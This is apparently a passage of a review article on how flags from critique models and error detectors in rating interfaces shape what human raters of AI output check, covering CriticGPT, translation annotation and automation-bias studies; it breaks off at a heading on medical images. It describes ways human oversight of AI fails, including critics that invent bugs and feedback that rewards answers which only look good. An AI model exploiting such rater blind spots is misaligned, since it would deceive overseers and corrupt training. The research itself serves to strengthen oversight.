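# Flagged passages in rating interfaces and their effect on what human raters check

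## What flagged passages are and how raters use them

A flagged passage is a stretch of text, code or translation that an interface marks as possibly wrong before a rater judges it. A rater is a person who reads an AI system's long answer and then scores it or lists its errors. The work is slow. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors paid to review AI-written code took a median of about fifty minutes per review, even though the snippets were mostly short.

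Flags are meant to help raters find errors faster, and the interfaces that show them are similar. McAleese and colleagues gave some of their contractors a review form already containing a model's comments, which the contractors could keep, edit, delete or add to. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators documents with error spans already marked. The translators could delete a span, change its boundaries or severity, or mark new ones, and were not told whether a colleague or a machine had marked the original spans. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, used a similar interface in which raters finished by scoring the whole translation from 0 to 100. In all these interfaces, raters are responsible for the whole text, but the flags cover only part of it. Raters may well check the flagged part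 more carefully, but it is disputed how flags affect their checking of the rest.

Errors that raters miss can affect more than the text being rated. Developers train many AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Training doesn't penalise errors that raters overlook. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that unreliable feedback can end up rewarding answers that only look good. Developers also use ratings to compare systems, so errors that raters consistently miss can lead developers to rank a worse system above a better one.

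Flags could make such blind spots worse by leading raters to share them. Tired or hurried raters miss different errors, so a developer can catch many of these by asking several people. But raters who see the same flags may all miss the same unflagged errors, in which case asking more people does not help. McAleese and colleagues concede a similar risk, that a model that criticises answers may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which could harm the model being trained.

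### Flags, support highlights and relevance highlights

Coloured text on a rating screen can be a flag, which marks a passage as possibly wrong, or a support highlight, which marks it as backed by evidence or by the input. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models tag the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that use them, and coloured both for the reader. Sixty-three students then had up to two minutes per answer to decide whether it was correct. The colours raised their accuracy on correct answers from 78.8% to 84.5%, but lowered it on wrong answers from 72.2% to 54.8%. The colours showed only that the answer used facts from the question, but the students seem to have taken them as a sign that the reasoning was sound too.

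Marks seem to work better when they also show contrary evidence. In *eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), thirty people looked for contradictions between an answer and its sources. They found 27.9% of the contradictions with links to whole documents, 23.4% with supporting sentences marked, and 51.9% with contradicting sentences marked as well. Chu and colleagues see signs of a "false-completeness bias" in the support-only version, as if readers took the supporting evidence to be all the evidence. With thirty people, though, the gap between 23.4% and 27.9% could easily be noise.

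A relevance highlight marks a passage as important for the decision but doesn't indicate whether the passage is right. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), Ramírez, Baez and colleagues asked crowd workers questions such as whether a paper's abstract described a study of older adults, and highlighted sentences that might help answer them. Highlighting saved the workers effort but did not make them more accurate, and poor highlights could make them less accurate. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the same technique in AI rating, where a tool called DxHF splits answers into separate claims and uses highlights to help raters compare them.

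The kinds of marks differ most in what they imply about unmarked text. Unmarked text seems to have passed a check when it appears beside a flag, but it seems unproven beside a support highlight and merely irrelevant beside a relevance highlight. A finding about one kind of mark therefore can't be applied to another without further argument.

### Where flags come from

Some flags come from a critique model, an AI model that points out problems in an answer. The one that McAleese and colleagues trained takes a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage. The rater gets a place to look and a reason she can test. That reason can be false, since McAleese and colleagues report that their critics sometimes described bugs that did not exist. They worry that this could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

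In translation, flags come from quality estimation, which automatically predicts where a translation is wrong without comparing it to a reference translation. Zouhar and colleagues used a system that prompts GPT-4 to list errors and their severity. They preferred a system that marks too much over one that marks too little, reasoning that a person can delete a wrong mark faster than they can scan a whole translation for an error the system missed.

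A third source is the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, and an interface can highlight the improbable ones. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains why this makes a poor flag in code. A new variable could have any of a hundred names, so whichever one the model picks has a low probability, even though nothing is wrong with it. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong token. In a test with 30 programmers, highlights on improbable tokens brought no benefit over plain code. Highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit sped up the work, but they were close to a best case because they were derived from other programmers' corrections of the same code.

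Newer methods score whole claims. In an example from *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. The method gives "Polish physicist" an uncertainty of 0.08 and "1901" an uncertainty of 0.81. The year is wrong, since she won the physics prize in 1903. Zhang and colleagues trained their scorer on repeated answers to the same question, treating a claim as more uncertain the less the model's other answers supported it. This catches guesses, but it has no obvious way to catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

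### Four cases, recall and precision

Suppose an AI system writes a report of 40 sentences, 5 of which contain an error. A flagging model marks 6 sentences, 3 of them correctly. Each sentence then falls into one of four cases.

| | Sentence contains an error | Sentence is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Flagged error: 3 | False flag: 3 |
| **Not flagged** | Unflagged error: 2 | Unflagged correct text: 32 |

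If a flag is correct, the rater has to confirm the error, and if it is false, she has to overrule it. If an error isn't flagged, she has to find it without help among 32 correct sentences that look just like it.

Flag recall is the share of real errors that carry a flag, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Flag precision is the share of flags that mark a real error, here 3 out of 6, or 50%. Both measure the flagger's output before any rater reads it, and raising one tends to lower the other. McAleese and colleagues found that a critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also reports more bugs that don't exist, and they do not know which balance helps raters most.

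By the same count, a sentence picked at random from the report has a 1 in 8 chance of containing an error. The chance is 1 in 2 for a flagged sentence and 1 in 17 for an unflagged one. A rater can therefore reasonably read the unflagged sentences a little faster, but she would be wrong to assume they are all correct, because they contain two of the five errors.

Measured flaggers have often fallen short of 60%. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared two automatic detectors with human annotators and found that the detectors covered only 36–49% of the errors the annotators had marked. One of the two ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer systems may do better. A stricter test came from the 2025 round of WMT, a yearly comparison of translation systems and of ways to evaluate them. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that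 the best automatic systems there reached 9–13% on character-level F1, against 47% for human annotators. F1 combines precision and recall, and counting it by characters is harsh because a flag that starts three words late loses points even though it still brings the rater to the right sentence. The human score of only 47% suggests that people often disagree about where an error lies, or whether there is one, so many experiments use seeded errors, which the experimenters put into the text themselves.

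### Where the rater looks and what the rater believes

Flags could lead a rater to spend more time on the marked sentences and less on the others, or to stop checking once she has dealt with the last flag. They could also lead her to believe that something has already checked the unmarked text and found no fault.

Flags can shift a rater's attention without changing her beliefs about the unflagged text, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a rater has ten minutes for the 40-sentence report and spends eight of them on the six flags. She skims the rest because time is running out, and she has no idea whether it is correct. A colleague with no time limit reads all 40 sentences at the same pace. He comes to an unflagged date that is wrong and looks slightly odd to him, but he assumes the model would have marked an error, so he reads on.

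Skimming unflagged text and trusting it probably reinforce each other, since someone who thinks a paragraph is safe has little reason to read it closely. They are still worth distinguishing because they show up in different measurements and call for different remedies. Reading times or eye tracking would show that a hurried rater skimmed the paragraph, but a rater who read it and trusted it would look diligent. Telling the trusting rater that the flagger misses two errors in five might prompt him to check the date, but it would do little for the hurried rater, who lacks the time to check.

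### Automation bias

Researchers have long studied lapses like these in aviation and process control, under the name automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with dividing it into omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows an automated cue that is wrong. On a rating screen, raters may therefore miss an error that isn't flagged or accept a flag that is false.

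Lyell and colleagues produced both forms in one experiment. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous drug on the list. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases with no alerts and in 8% of cases when an alert correctly flagged it. In the remaining cases, the system flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one. The students then missed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases and wrongly withheld the safe drug in 64%.

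These effects are large, but the false alert and the missing alert always came together, so the error rates cannot show what caused them. The students may have spent their effort on the false alert, or they may have taken the lack of an alert about the other drug as a sign that it was safe. Knowing where people looked would not settle the question either. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier work in which some people followed wrong advice after viewing all the information they needed to reject it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

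*Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into finding other information. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. An unflagged sentence comes close to such advice, although the machine never states it. A flag is much closer to a verdict than to evidence, and Jain and colleagues found that raters checking facts in AI-written sentences relied too heavily on an assistant that displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. The raters did not over-rely on one that displayed only search results and quoted evidence.

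Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. A rater may be able to delete a false flag with one click, but has to find a missed error before adding it.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the systems' overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may do little to prevent the bias. Lyell and colleagues had told their students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the drug reference, which was open to them throughout.

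### Two views of flags

One view is that flags help on balance because they direct a rater's limited time to the places where errors are most likely. The other is that flags narrow the search, so that raters deal with the flagged passages, skim the rest, and overlook errors they would have found on a clean page. The two sides disagree about whether raters examine a flagged passage or just accept the flag, and whether they miss more unflagged errors than they would with no flags on the page. They also disagree about whether raters take the absence of a flag as approval, and how high the flags' recall and precision must be before the extra errors raters find because of flags outnumber the ones they miss because of them.

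## The case that flags help raters find more errors

People who favour flags point first to how much raters miss without them. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to review code. These contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code and look things up, but they caught far fewer seeded bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, since contractors working alone made fewer comments, and then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

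Specialists also miss many errors in long reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports from fields in which they had published. The answers to 143 of the claims were known, and 120 of these claims were seeded errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so even if they misjudged every correct claim, they also misjudged at least 33 seeded errors. More thorough checking is hard to arrange, because one claim can take hours to check and a report can contain hundreds.

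Supporters add that checking a suspected error takes less work than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a test puzzle built on this idea. The puzzle lists conditions on nine true-or-false variables and asks for values that meet them all. A rater looking for a fault in a proposed answer may have to check every condition. If a critique names one condition, such as "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", the rater only has to look up three values. The condition fails if g is true and the other two are false. Rejecting a false critique would take no more than the same three look-ups.

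Real flags can be much harder to dismiss. McAleese and colleagues show their critic's comments on a short encryption function. According to one comment, the code imports a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. According to another, the code throws away a tag needed to detect tampering. They note that at least one of the critic's comments on this function is false, but a rater would need to know the library to tell which.

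OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the hope that assistants would point out flaws people overlook, so that people could keep training models whose work they can no longer check alone. In the long run, OpenAI wanted assistants it could trust with all the mental work of evaluation, so that people would only have to say what they prefer.

### Critiques of summaries

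In the experiment behind that hope, Saunders and colleagues gave hired raters a passage of roughly two to four thousand tokens, a question such as what the story's setting was, and a short summary that answered it. The raters wrote down as many faults in the summary as they could find, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model, sorted by the model's predictions of how helpful each would be. Raters who saw critiques could adopt any of them with a click and then edit it.

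Some of the summaries came from the model, some from people doing the task honestly, and some from people who had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters with critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters working alone. They found the deliberate flaw in 45% of cases, compared with 27% for raters working alone. With critiques, raters found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and the average score they gave those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

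Saunders and colleagues checked whether raters had reached these totals by accepting bad critiques. They asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge every critique of those summaries. The writers considered 71% of the critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. Help did not noticeably change how long the raters took.

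The effect on the raters' own searching is less clear. Saunders and colleagues report that raters adopted about as many model critiques as unaided raters found faults. If the total rose by half, the assisted raters wrote about half as many critiques of their own as the unaided raters did. The model may have listed faults the raters would have written down anyway, or the raters may have looked less hard once they had a list.

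Two features of the task limit what we can infer from it about flags in long texts. Most of the model's critiques were about omissions from the summary, which are hard to show by marking a passage. The task was also easy, since OpenAI says people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Even so, assisted raters missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

The model may be able to detect some of the flaws that its critiques don't mention. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling whether a summary was flawed than at naming the flaw, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A rater who sees only the written critiques doesn't learn about possible flaws the model detected but didn't describe.

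### CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code with CriticGPT, a critique model in the GPT-4 family. In one example, a function should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it enforces this by testing whether a file's path begins with those characters. CriticGPT quotes that line and writes that a folder with a similar name would also pass. This is a real security hole, because the function would open files in "/safedir2". CriticGPT also criticizes the function for opening files only for reading, which the task never ruled out. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstates the issues it raises here other than the security hole.

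McAleese and colleagues drew their training data largely from seeded bugs. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. In one case, the original code made several separate empty lists, and the edited code made several references to a single list, so a change made through one reference appeared in all of them. Contractors tried each bug on an existing critic and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly.

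The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the doctored code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. McAleese and colleagues used these rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a reward model to predict people's judgements.

Contractors whose review form came pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments often left comments unchanged or deleted them. They reworded comments less often and seldom added their own. Their finished reviews left out fewer serious problems than reviews by contractors working alone, but no fewer than CriticGPT's own critiques. The assisted reviews also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs than the unaided reviews, but fewer than CriticGPT's critiques. So the contractors contributed mostly by removing bad comments.

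Other contractors compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's answers, they preferred assisted reviews to unaided ones in 60.4% of comparisons, and CriticGPT's unedited critiques to unaided reviews in 62.8%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so these results show no sign that human editing made the critiques more useful to a reader, even though it removed false claims.

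CriticGPT also found problems in answers that people had already passed. McAleese and colleagues ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it flagged a problem, another rater reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time.

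The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, whereas the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Part of the gap therefore comes from CriticGPT picking out worse answers, and at most the rest comes from its critiques helping raters see what is wrong. A developer could still use CriticGPT to decide which answers to check again.

In another experiment, with harder code, contractors had twenty minutes to say which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running either. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to get problems hard enough for the contractors, but only one critique for each solution.

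### Trading highlights against false claims

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also reports more that don't exist, so McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets them choose how many passages a critique highlights.

1. The program writes the marks that open a quotation, which forces the critic to quote part of the code and comment on it. The critic does this four times, producing four draft critiques.
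2. The reward model scores the drafts, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program opens a new quotation at the end of each of these two, and the critic continues each one in four ways. This produces eight longer drafts.
4. The program repeats the scoring and extending until it has done four rounds in all. The first round yields 4 drafts and the other three yield 8 each, which makes 28.
5. From all 28, the program picks the draft with the highest value of

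 reward score + (length bonus × number of highlights).

The length bonus sets the trade-off between highlighting more passages and avoiding doubtful claims. In an invented example, one draft has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, while another has five highlights and a score of 0.4 because some of its claims look doubtful. With a bonus of 0.1 per highlight, the shorter draft scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 1.9 to 1.6. Developers can therefore make the critic flag more or fewer passages by changing the bonus, without retraining it.

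McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT at four settings, which averaged between two and five highlights per critique, and used the setting that averaged four for most of their results. More highlights made the critiques more complete but also added false claims. At a given rate of false claims, reviews by contractors working with CriticGPT left out fewer serious problems than critiques from the models alone, which is the study's best evidence that a person adds something to the critic.

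### Bugs that the critic missed

McAleese and colleagues did not measure whether seeing CriticGPT's comments led contractors to find fewer of the bugs it had missed. This can happen even when contractors find more bugs in total. Suppose some code contains 100 bugs and the critic flags 70 of them. A contractor working alone finds 21 of those 70 and 9 of the others. With the flags, she confirms all 70 but finds only 3 of the others. Her total rises from 30 to 73, but she misses six bugs that she would have found alone.

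With seeded bugs, experimenters could in principle identify the ones the critic missed and compare how often contractors found them with and without the critic's comments. The published results are only suggestive. Contractors seldom added comments, and their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's. They may have stopped searching, or CriticGPT may have left little they could find.

The study also does not train a model on the assisted reviews. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs produces better training data, but warn that new, consistent biases might prevent this. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced plans to use such critics in the company's rating work, says that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the critic has invented.

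*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives an idea of how large a consistent bias can get. In an experiment with 410 crowd workers on subjective labelling tasks, workers who saw a model's suggested labels adopted many of them, which moved the overall pattern of labels towards the model's. These workers were no faster, but they felt more confident. When the researchers graded models against these labels, some F1 scores were up to 0.56 higher than against labels from unaided workers. Flags on factual errors would probably shift ratings less, because a suggested label influences raters more than a flag does, and raters have less basis for rejecting a suggestion when the task is subjective.

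### Later studies of assisted raters

Huang and colleagues provide more recent evidence that people can use a model's objections well. Specialists first labelled claims alone, and then an AI agent checked the same claims. Where it disagreed, the specialists saw its verdict and reasons and decided whether to change their label. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% with the first agent, and reached 90.9% after two stronger ones. The study had no group that took a second look without an agent, so some of the gain may come from the second look itself.

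The first round shows who corrected whom.

| First label and agent's verdict | Specialist right afterwards | Specialist wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | 64 | 0 |
| **Specialist wrong, agent right** | 32 | 8 |
| **Specialist right, agent wrong** | 19 | 4 |
| **Both wrong** | 0 | 16 |

Where the specialists had been right and the agent wrong, they kept the right answer in 19 of 23 cases, so they were not simply deferring to the agent. They also ended up more accurate than the agent, which was right on 104 of the 143 claims (about 73%). But they corrected none of the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because the procedure has specialists recheck a claim only when the agent disagrees with them. A shared mistake therefore remains unless a better agent catches it. These specialists also judged every claim before seeing any objection, so the result may not carry over to pre-filled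 forms, where the flags are there from the start.

Graders of mathematical proofs also seem to like the help. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking such proofs still relies mainly on experts, which is expensive. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges who had already graded several hundred proofs started receiving summaries from a model, o4-mini, which was told not to give a final verdict. The judges reported working faster and detecting errors more accurately. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini before and after the change. This comparison could reveal judges drifting towards the model's verdicts, but the judges' impressions of their own accuracy are weak evidence about errors they never noticed.

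Flags do less harm in material that people would not otherwise have checked, because there is no careful reading for them to displace. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a problem that an AI reviewer had raised, and that if the criticism was correct, the paper's core data were basically wrong. The scientists did not always check such findings fully themselves. One judged a finding apparently correct without going through all the code, and another used an AI coding tool to check some findings.

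*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later OpenAI code reviewer that the company's developers use in everyday work. They changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Unlike CriticGPT, this reviewer can search a whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz and colleagues let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers ignore a noisy tool and that each finding should be worth the effort of checking it. They have seen fewer cases in which accepted code later needed a bug fix, but give no figure. They also call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams might take a review without comments as a guarantee.

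Other kinds of assistance have helped less. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and told them the model was usually but not always right. In one experiment, half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. In another, half received the model's guidance on how to check its claims online. Neither improved accuracy overall, although the two-sided arguments helped when the model was wrong. The participants were judging answers outside their expertise, with no particular passage to check, so the result is stronger evidence against general advice from a model than against specific flags.

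### What people still add

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people using a chatbot had beaten both unaided people and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had talked with the model for more than one turn. Answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest could explain much of their success. That strategy has less advantage as models become able to answer the questions people can already answer.

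A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In 2024, CriticGPT was already better than the contractors at catching deliberately inserted bugs, and critic models have improved a great deal since.

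Some developers have therefore replaced human raters with models. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic of mathematical solutions to supervise other models automatically. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) began with experts grading proofs, and later showed graders several model-written analyses of each proof to point out possible problems. Shao and colleagues observed that reviewing reported problems is easier than finding them, and that models could learn to do the reviewing too. In the last two rounds of training, models did all the labelling. They searched each proof for problems several times, then checked in further runs whether the reported problems were real. A proof received full marks if no problem was confirmed. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

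People still seem to matter for harder or less standard work. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a pipeline for grading research-level proofs raised a model's agreement with human evaluations of the accompanying code from 54.2% to 63.3%, so the model and the humans still disagreed on more than a third. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on manuscripts from one venue and concluded that current models may be useful for writing comments under human oversight but should not score or screen papers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's marks correlated highly with experts' marks on olympiad-style proofs. The automatic grader could catch details that human graders might overlook, but it sometimes missed high-level logical errors.

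A person can correct that kind of grader in two ways, by rejecting its false flags and by finding the logical errors it missed. McAleese and colleagues have good evidence that contractors reject false flags. To find the missed errors, raters have to keep reading the unflagged text critically, and studies of critique models have hardly tested whether they do.

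## The case that flags narrow the search

Critics of flags can accept that flags help people confirm more errors, but worry that raters will neglect the unflagged text. In the 40-sentence report described earlier, half the flags led to an error, while a rater reading the unflagged text would find one error per 17 sentences. After a few such reports, she knows that she finds more errors for the same effort by checking flags. She gets little evidence against skimming the rest, because she learns of an error she missed only if someone else finds it and tells her.

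If this is right, better flags narrow the search more, because raters who rely on them are right more often. Skill also offers little protection. A rater's knowledge of Python or German only helps on lines she reads with some suspicion, so an expert would start to perform like a novice outside the flagged passages.

Experiments on AI-assisted code review and translation test these claims most directly. Older evidence comes from word processors, military displays and radiology, which have used automatic marks for much longer.

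### Spelling and grammar checkers

The wavy underlines in a word processor are flags, and in an experiment published in 2005, researchers tested how these underlines affect editing. They asked 65 students at a university in the north-eastern United States to improve a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The checker was on for 37 students and off for the other 28. The letter had five errors that the checker underlined, five that it missed, and five correct passages that it underlined. One of the missed errors was "Go ahead with the complete role-out", where "role" should be "roll". The checker's flag recall and flag precision, as defined earlier, were both 50%.

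The researchers give an example of how a false flag can do damage. Word underlines "regression" in "Multiple regression was run" and suggests "regressions". If the writer accepts, Word then underlines "was" and suggests "were". The result is grammatical but describes several analyses instead of one.

The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their verbal scores on university admissions tests. They expected the checker to help both groups with the errors it caught, and to mislead mainly the weaker writers when it was wrong.

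As expected, both groups left fewer of the underlined errors in the letter when the checker was on, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. But both groups also wrongly changed more of the correct passages that Word had underlined, and verbal ability made no significant difference. With the checker off, the stronger writers left far fewer of the errors that Word did not underline than the weaker writers did. With it on, the stronger writers left about twice as many of these errors as they had with it off, and did no better than the weaker writers.

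The critics predict this pattern. Stronger writers who worked without the checker found these errors, so the underlines elsewhere in the letter seem to have stopped those who used it from finding them. The researchers concluded that these students relied too much on the software and did not look for what it had missed. But the researchers could not observe how the students searched. They counted only the errors left in the finished letters, which do not show whether the students skimmed the unmarked text or trusted it.

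The experiment was small. Splitting 65 students by ability and by checker leaves about sixteen in each group, and they all edited the same letter. The letter had only five unflagged errors, so "twice as many" means a difference of at most two and a half errors per student.

The software is also old. An earlier analysis of the same version of Word found that it caught only six of the twenty most common grammar errors and gave wrong advice on two of those. A current language model would easily catch "role-out". The errors that a modern flagger misses are probably harder for people to spot too, so raters who rely on its flags may miss fewer errors that they would easily have caught themselves. But students in 2005 had ample chance to learn that Word makes mistakes, and many still followed its advice. Raters may find it harder to stay wary of a tool whose mistakes they seldom notice.

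### Attentional tunnelling

Attentional tunnelling means concentrating on a cued place and failing to notice things elsewhere. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, studied it for the US Army, which was considering helmets that project information over a soldier's view. Sixteen people, half of them military, stood in a room with images of hilly terrain on three walls and searched for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and a marker showed when one of these targets had come into view, but the soldiers and the other mines had no cue.

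The mines are the cleanest measure of the benefit because the same object appeared with and without a cue. People found mines much faster with a cue, but they eventually found nearly all of them with or without one.

The drawback of cueing appeared with a fourth kind of target, a nuclear device that was occasionally placed close to a tank or a soldier. Yeh and colleagues had told people that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and had adjusted the contrast so that it stood out more than the ordinary targets. People found it 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank, even though the arrow had directed them to within 15 degrees of it.

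Part of this gap may come from how the trials ended. The display went dark once someone reported a target, so an arrow that led quickly to the tank also left people less time to notice the device. A rater, by contrast, can keep reading after she has confirmed a flagged error. The comparison also involves two different objects, since the cued neighbour was always a tank and the uncued one always a soldier.

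In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens then compared cues that were 100% reliable with cues that were 75% reliable. Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and looked for camouflaged targets. Reliable cues helped them find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller at 75%. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), which seems to cover the same research, also reports that people found more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

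This supports the claim that better cues narrow the search more. It also makes the benefit and the harm hard to separate, because someone who has seen a cue fail keeps looking elsewhere but gets less help from the cue when it is right.

The effect is less consistent in newer experiments. In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024), people played a video game in which they clicked on threats. Cues marked the common threats but never a rare one. In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and people with cues tended to miss it more often, but the increase was not clear. In the second, each person met the rare threat once, and people with cues missed it more often. A third experiment, in virtual reality, repeated that result for informative cues. In *Enhancing visual search performance* (2024), cues sped up searches in all three experiments and people followed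 wrong cues, but they showed only a trend towards missing the important uncued target.

The results of Nicoll's first two experiments may differ partly because people who have met a rare threat several times start to look out for it. Raters are in a similar position because they know a text may contain errors anywhere, but they may be less prepared for kinds of error that the flagger never marks. If every flag a rater sees marks a wrong date or name, she may stop thinking about whether the argument holds together.

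### Early quitting

Tunnelling concerns where people look, whereas early quitting means they end a search sooner than they would have without the cue. An experiment published in 2024 tested whether marks that are often right cause early quitting.

The researchers asked 163 people, nearly all of them online, to look for a slightly irregular letter T among rotated Ls. Each image held twelve letters on a grainy background that imitated breast tissue, and one image in three contained a T. People pressed one key if they saw a T and another if they thought there was none. Each person saw 300 images after some practice, in one of three conditions:

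- In the control condition, no image had a cue.
- In the high-predictive condition, every image with a T had a red circle, which surrounded the T 75% of the time and an L the other 25%.
- In the low-predictive condition, every image with a T also had a circle, but it surrounded the T only 25% of the time.

In both cue conditions, half of the images without a T had a circle around an L. People in both conditions were also given the same instructions. They were told that the circle would sometimes mark the target, but had to work out how often.

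| | No cues | Low-predictive | High-predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed the T, circle on the T** | – | 16% | 11% |
| **Missed the T, circle on an L** | – | 38% | 58% |
| **Missed the T, all images with a T** | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| **Time to answer correctly that there was no T, circle present** | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |
| **Time to answer correctly that there was no T, no circle** | 4.4 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

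People with high-predictive cues did best overall, but when the circle was in the wrong place, they missed 58% of the targets, compared with 37% for people who had no cues. They also gave up sooner on images without a T. They were faster than the other groups even when no circle appeared, and a circle on an L sped them up by another quarter of a second. Low-predictive cues caused no such harm, although people still looked at the circled letter early.

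Out of every 100 targets, the high-predictive circles marked 75. People found about 67 of these, and would have found about 47 without the circles. They found 10 or 11 of the 25 unmarked targets, but would have found about 16 without the circles. The circles therefore helped people find about 20 more marked targets but led them to miss about 5 more unmarked ones.

Some of the quitting was reasonable. In the high-predictive condition, once a person had found an L in the circle, the chance that a T was elsewhere in the image was 1 in 5, compared with 1 in 3 without cues. In the low-predictive condition it was 3 in 7, so people had more reason to keep searching after a false cue than with no cue at all. People had a rough sense of this, since those with high-predictive cues gave a lower estimate of how often a T was elsewhere. The researchers conclude that early quitting is at least partly strategic.

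People also seem to pick up the habit quickly. In an exploratory analysis of the first 30 images, they already missed more targets and answered faster with high-predictive cues. Telling people to ignore the cues may not completely undo the habit. In a similar search task by Kunar and Watson (2023), people told to ignore the cues were less affected by wrong ones but still relied on the cues somewhat.

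### Marks on medical images

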